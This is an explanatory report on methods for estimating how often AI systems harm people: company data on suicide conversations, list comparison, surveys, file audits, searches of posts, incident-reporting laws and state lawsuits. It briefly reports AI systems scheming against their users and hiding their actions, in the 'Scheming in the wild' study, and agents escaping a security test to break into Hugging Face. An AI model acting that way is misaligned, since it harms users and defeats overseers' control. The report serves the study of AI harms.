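Sending a hiring system paired applications can reveal a bias, but not how many people the system has already turned away or who they are. To learn that, researchers and regulators need sources that don't depend on victims suing. They can use company data, comparisons of lists, surveys, random checks of files, public posts, mandatory reports and the powers of public prosecutors, though all of these miss some cases.

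### An estimate from a company's own figures

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* starts from this figure to estimate how often chatbots respond badly to Americans who talk about suicide or self-harm. A bad response is one that encourages the idea or fails to discourage it. The estimate has three steps:

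1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025, and about 18% of them were American. OpenAI's share of web traffic to chatbots fell from about 75% to 60%. Scaling up for the other companies gives 34 million Americans using some chatbot each week at the start and 243 million at the end.
2. If 0.15% of them talk about suicide in a given week, that is about 51,000 conversations a week at the start and 365,000 at the end. Adding up the months gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
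3. OpenAI had also published how often its models responded well in tests. From these results the researchers put the share of bad responses at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after the release of GPT-5, and 8% from October. That gives about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harmful conversations rose by a factor of 1.7 while conversations about suicide tripled, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. The researchers call this trend "mitigating". They ran a simulation that allowed the harm totals to be wrong by a factor of about two and the exposure totals by a factor of 1.5. It gave a 59% chance that the trend was mitigating and a 10% chance that it was escalating. The remaining 32% was inconclusive.

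The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Dividing those 12 by the estimated 4 million harmful conversations would not give a recording rate, because most of the conversations probably did not end in an injury, and the database mostly records deaths and other events that reach the news. If one harmful conversation in 10,000 had led to physical self-harm, there would have been 400 injuries in 2025, and the database's six individual cases would be 1.5% of them. At one in 100,000, there would have been 40 injuries, and the six cases would be 15%. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth. The database isn't an independent check on the estimate either, since one of its 12 entries for 2025 summarises a statement by OpenAI about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

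The estimate also applies OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot. By the end of 2025 other companies had almost 40% of the users, and Google, the largest of them, had published nothing comparable by May 2026. If the other chatbots had kept responding badly 60% of the time, the total for 2025 would be about 5.2 million, or 43% of conversations. That is still an improvement on 2024, so the direction of the trend doesn't depend on other companies having improved as fast as OpenAI.

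The size of the totals is less certain. OpenAI measured bad responses on conversations it described as challenging, so ordinary conversations probably went better and both totals are probably too high. The 0.15% comes from a single report in late 2025, and the researchers applied it to all of 2024, when people may have confided in chatbots less. Outsiders can't check any of this without access to the conversations.

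For some harms, the public data are too poor for even a rough estimate. The American Civil Liberties Union has documented two wrongful arrests a year due to face recognition from 2022 to 2024. Seven federal agencies ran about 60,000 face recognition searches between 2018 and April 2023, but state and local police run most searches, and nobody keeps a full count. Researchers concluded that they could not tell whether these wrongful arrests were becoming more common.

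### Comparing two lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same arithmetic, called *capture-recapture*, works on two lists of incidents.

Suppose one list has 60 cases, another has 50, and 20 cases are on both. The second list contains 20 of the first list's 60 cases, or one third. If it also contains one third of all the other cases, its 50 cases are one third of the total, so the total is 150. In general,

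N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of cases on both. The two lists hold 90 different cases between them, so about 60 are on neither. With lists this short the estimate is rough, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 110 to 185.

The formula works only if being on one list makes a case no more likely to be on the other. The two main AI incident databases don't meet this condition because both draw on the news. Suppose 15,000 people suffer a harm and journalists cover 150 of the cases. One database lists 60 of these, the other lists 50, and by chance 20 appear in both. The formula gives 150, the number of cases that reached the news. It would give the same answer if the true total were 1,500 or 150,000, because cases that journalists didn't cover can't appear on either list.

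The result can be too low even as a count of cases in the news, because both databases are more likely to include famous cases. If 50 of the 150 cases are famous, each database might include 80% of those but only 20% of the other 100. Each would then have 60 cases, with about 36 in both, and the formula would give 100 instead of 150.

Other mistakes push the estimate up. If a researcher fails to match 5 of the 20 cases that appear in both databases, the estimate rises from 150 to 200. Matches are easy to miss when one database splits a long-running story into several entries and the other gives it a different title.

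Researchers who have three or more lists can partly correct for lists that overlap too much. Peru's truth commission did this in 2003 and estimated that about 69,000 people had died in the country's internal conflict, compared with about 24,000 deaths that witnesses had reported to it. In 2019 the economist Silvio Rendon reanalysed the data and estimated about 48,000. Both estimates are far above the reported number, but the gap between them shows how much the result can depend on the statistical model.

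For AI harms, comparing lists that cases reach by different routes, such as court complaints and a company's support tickets, would work better than comparing two collections of news. The comparison would still miss everyone who never noticed the injury, because they neither sue nor contact support.

### Asking a random sample of people

Surveys can find people who recognised a harm but told nobody, and can help turn an official count of complaints into an estimate of victims. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025, of which about 4,400 mentioned AI. Around 62,000 of the complaints concerned cryptocurrency scams, of a type the FBI associates with AI-generated images and voices. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private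 group that handles consumer complaints. *A pragmatic classification framework* therefore multiplies the 62,000 complaints by about 20 to estimate around 1.24 million victims.

The estimate of 1.24 million people is probably too high. Those who complained had lost about $117,000 each on average, while the surveys covered mass-market fraud, in which most people lose far less. Someone who loses $117,000 is surely more likely to call the FBI than someone who loses $50. If all 1.24 million had lost as much as those who complained, the total would be about $146 billion in a year. The researchers also could not tell how many of these scams used AI.

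Surveys are worst at measuring rare harms, because even a low rate of mistaken answers can outnumber the real cases. Suppose an AI system has seriously harmed 0.1% of the population, and 1% of everyone else wrongly says yes to the question. A survey of 10,000 people would find 10 real cases and about 100 mistaken ones. Surveys work well for harms that are common and easy to recognise, such as sexual deepfakes. They also measure exposure well. In a 2025 survey, 52% of American teenagers said they regularly used AI companions. Researchers need figures like this to judge whether a dozen lawsuits is many for the number of people exposed.

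### Reviewing a random sample of files

The hospital studies, which found that under 3% of negligently injured patients made a claim, did not rely on patients noticing anything. The same method could work wherever an AI system leaves a file behind. For an insurer that uses software to recommend refusals, it would go like this:

1. A regulator draws 2,000 refusals at random from the insurer's records.
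2. Following the hospital studies' procedure, doctors decide whether each patient should have had the treatment, without knowing what the software recommended.
3. The regulator checks which of the wrongly refused patients appealed, complained or sued.

If 5% of the refusals were wrong, the doctors would find about 100 wrong ones, enough to put the error rate between roughly 4% and 6%. That estimate would cover all refusals, whereas the 90% error rate in the complaint over UnitedHealth's nH Predict model covers only those that patients appealed.

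The main obstacle is access to insurers' files. Insurers have no reason to share them with outsiders, so someone with legal authority has to demand them. The files also have to contain enough information to judge each case, so Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep logs of what their AI agents did and give them to investigators on request.

A single file also can't show a small bias in hiring, and an AI company's files wouldn't show what a user did after closing the app.

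### Searching public posts

People who would never sue or call a journalist often post a screenshot. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, used this to look for AI systems that acted against their users' wishes or hid what they were doing. They searched X, the social network formerly called Twitter, from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026, and narrowed the results down in stages:

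| Stage | Posts or incidents left |
|---|---|
| Posts that mentioned AI along with words for misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat | 3,391,950 |
| After a cheap language model removed clearly irrelevant posts | 183,420 |
| After a stronger model scored the evidence from 0 to 9 and kept posts with at least 5 | 895 |
| After merging posts about the same event | 698 |

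The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of 1.7 and negative posts about AI in general by 1.3, so the rise in incidents wasn't just people complaining more about AI. But several companies released new AI agents during those months, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues had no figure for how much more people were using agents by March. The rise therefore doesn't show that each agent had become more likely to misbehave.

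The AI Incident Database had captured only a small fraction of the 698 incidents, according to the paper. Most of the 698 did little lasting damage, and minor failures such as a deleted folder rarely make the news. The method is probably most useful for finding these failures early, within hours of someone posting about them.

The total of 698 incidents is uncertain. Of these, 516 scored exactly 5, so a threshold one point higher would have left 182. The stronger model agreed well with two human experts, but on a test of only 52 posts. If it wrongly passed 0.2% of the 183,420 screened posts, about 370 of the 895 that passed would be mistakes, and the test was too small to rule this out. Screenshots can also be fake, although the scoring penalised jokes, promotions and doubtful evidence.

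X users also don't represent everyone who uses AI. Many are programmers, which helps explain why coding agents appear so often. Some professionals can't post their employer's files, and a patient whose insurer refused treatment has no transcript to share.

### Laws that require companies to report

A reporting law moves the task of noticing harm from the victim to the company. How many missing cases it recovers depends on what counts as an incident, who receives the report and whether the public sees it.

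| Rule | Applies from | Who reports | What they must report | Recipient | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most advanced general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Developers | Serious incidents | EU AI Office | No requirement |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products | Developers and organisations that use the systems | Serious incidents | National authorities | No requirement |
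| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of the largest models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | State emergency services office | Only anonymised summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | 2027 | Large developers | Much the same as in California | State government | No requirement |
| US crash-reporting order | 2021 | Named carmakers and operators of automated vehicles | Crashes above a damage or injury threshold | Federal road safety regulator | Yes |

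According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in May 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software, credit scoring and exam scoring among the high-risk uses. People are least likely to notice harms from these uses, so reports about them would add a lot to what courts and databases show, but the rules will not apply for another year.

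Companion chatbots are not on the Act's high-risk list, so a death linked to one would fall under its reporting rules mainly if the chatbot ran on one of the most advanced general-purpose models, and only after the developer had accepted that its model might have contributed. California sets a much higher threshold, counting a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. A single suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would almost certainly not have to be reported to the state.

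These thresholds were tested in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that OpenAI notified the EU, while Californian officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report this break-in but may not require companies to report future ones. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) adds that the Act may cover models that a company never releases, which matters because companies often run such tests on unreleased models.

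Reporting to an authority doesn't necessarily inform anyone else. GovAI points out that the public learned of the recent break-ins from AI companies, the firms they had breached, independent researchers and government evaluators. It also notes that EU rules don't require an outside investigation after a report. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the European Commission has since begun questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

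*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) lists China and South Korea among the places that had reporting duties for general-purpose AI by November 2025. China's rule requires companies to report illegal content, which concerns what a chatbot may say more than who gets hurt. California's law also lets members of the public report incidents to the state, so in principle a victim's family can report a case that the company has missed.

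### Why crash reports work better

The American crash order is the most complete of these systems. A company must report a crash if automated driving was in use within 30 seconds of the impact and the crash met one of several criteria, such as a deployed airbag, a collision with a pedestrian, a hospital visit or enough property damage. *A pragmatic classification framework* counts 537 matching reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. Automated vehicles drove an estimated 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from more than nine reports per million miles to about five and a half.

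This calculation also has weaknesses. The researchers had to piece together the mileage from an industry association's estimates and announcements by Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator. Several companies can report the same crash. The regulator also raised the threshold for reporting minor damage in June 2025, so the later count may omit some scrapes. Still, these errors are small compared with those in the self-harm estimate.

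Self-driving car crashes are easy to report because the car's sensors record the impact and the company knows that its software was driving. When a chatbot conversation slowly makes a lonely user worse, no sensor records the harm, and the company doesn't know that its software caused it.

Companies can also omit facts from their reports. In 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, hit a pedestrian after another car had thrown her into its path. The robotaxi then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to the regulator did not mention the dragging, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The regulator could discover the omission because there was video and the injured woman was in hospital.

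### Drug side effects and AI medical devices

Medicine has had systems for reporting side effects for decades, and they still miss most cases. In the United States, drug companies must report the serious side effects they learn of, while reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared reports with better counts of side effects. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported. For particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%.

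Requiring drug companies to report harms doesn't help much if they never hear about them. A doctor has to suspect the drug rather than the illness, and then take the time to report it. A law requiring AI companies to report what they know would have the same problem when harm happens out of their view, such as when a user stops answering a chatbot and ends up in hospital.

Makers of medical devices in the United States must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, and hospitals have similar duties. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) found about 940 reports linked to some 820 AI devices cleared since 2010, and nearly all the reports concerned fewer than five of the devices. Failures of the other devices are more likely to be unreported than rare. When an algorithm overlooks a tumour, for example, the doctor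 may never learn that it did.

In 2024 Handley and colleagues read 429 safety reports about AI-enabled devices. They judged that AI might have played a part in about a quarter of the incidents. About a third of the reports had too little information to tell, even though someone had noticed a problem and reported it.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting in American health care missed incidents and produced data that nobody could properly compare. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, it recommends combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports from professionals and the public. That seems right for AI, because the company has the logs and the victim knows what happened afterwards. Even incomplete reports can help prevent harm, as the anaesthetists' pooled claims seem to have done.

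### Fear of lawsuits

Companies may report less if their reports can end up in court. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes proposals for a national AI incident database in the United States, which has none. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, said such reporting could lead to litigation, and that an overly broad rule could collect a lot of useless information. Caroline Jeanmaire of the Future Society, a nonprofit that supports the database, replied that a company that reports incidents and learns from them has evidence that it acted reasonably.

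Her argument is plausible for a company that fixed the problem, but weaker for one that reported a fault in March and had done nothing about it by September. McGregor's explanation for companies' silence, that a written account of a harm helps the plaintiff's lawyer, fits the second company better.

Aviation partly solved this by separating the two purposes. Pilots and others can report their mistakes to a system run by NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, keeps their names confidential and can offer them some protection from penalties. The aviation regulator has a separate system for mandatory reports. Wei and Heim examined nine industries and found that a single system rarely succeeds both in teaching people about accidents and in holding someone responsible. This suggests that AI needs a confidential channel for near misses and a separate public duty to report serious injuries. The confidential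 channel would not help victims, who would still need the facts to bring a claim.

### Governments as plaintiffs

A state or federal agency can act without any injured person coming forward. Stan reports that Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, calling ChatGPT a dangerous product, and wants to hold the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. California sued on 16 November, according to the *Los Angeles Times* story *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). It alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. According to state officials, California's AI law did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

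The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can demand documents before deciding whether to sue. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the FTC had demanded documents from the two companies in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

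With such powers, an agency could get evidence that no outside researcher can. It could ask OpenAI, for example, how many complaints the company received each month in each category on its dispute form, which of them it settled, and what its own tests had found before a release. A private plaintiff may obtain some of this material, but usually only after surviving a motion to dismiss.

Public enforcement still depends on an agency choosing a target. Agencies learn of most AI incidents from the press or from the companies, so their cases tend to concern harms that were already visible. They have limited staff, and politics affects which companies they pursue. Texas's attorney general took 13 years to bring a first case under the state's biometric privacy law. In most investigations, the FTC also keeps the information it collects confidential unless it sues or settles, so it can learn how many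 people a product harmed without the public finding out.

### Choosing and combining methods

The methods differ most in whether they can find a harm that the victim never noticed, and in whether they give a total.

| Method | Finds harms the victim never noticed? | Gives a total? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from company data | Yes, if the company looks for them | Yes, but often of conversations rather than injuries | Outsiders can't check the figures |
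| Overlap between two lists | No | Yes, but only of cases that could reach the lists | Lists that share a source give too low a number |
| Population survey | No | Yes, for common harms | Mistaken answers swamp rare harms |
| Random review of files | Yes | Yes, for the files it covers | Needs access, and misses what happens outside the file |
| Search of public posts | Rarely | No | Unknown exposure, and posters aren't typical users |
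| Mandatory reports | Yes, if the company notices | Only of incidents above the threshold | High thresholds and little publicity |
| Public enforcement | Yes, through internal documents | Sometimes, for one company | Few cases, mostly about harms already in the news |

For refused loans, benefits and jobs, a random review of the files is the best choice, because the files exist and most victims don't know they were harmed. For chatbots, a sample of conversations scored by outsiders would show how often a system responds badly, but learning how many users were injured would also require linking them to hospital or death records. That raises serious privacy problems. Health researchers usually handle similar problems by letting a trusted body match the records and release only totals. Public posts seem most useful for finding harms from AI agents, because users can see what went wrong and often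 say so.

A random review can also be used to estimate what share of harms a cheaper count captures. Suppose a regulator reviews enough files to find 40 harms, and 2 of them are in a public database. This suggests that the database records about 5% of such harms, so its 200 entries would imply a total of about 4,000. But with only 2 matches, the true share could be anywhere from 0.6% to 17%, and the total anywhere from 1,200 to 33,000. A review that found 400 harms, 20 of them in the database, would narrow the range to between about 2,600 and 6,500. If one file in 20 contains a harm, the regulator would have to read 8,000 files to find 400, about as many as the 7,817 that physicians read for the Harvard study in the 1980s. The regulator would also have to repeat the review after a famous lawsuit or a new reporting law, since either could change the share of harms that reach the database.
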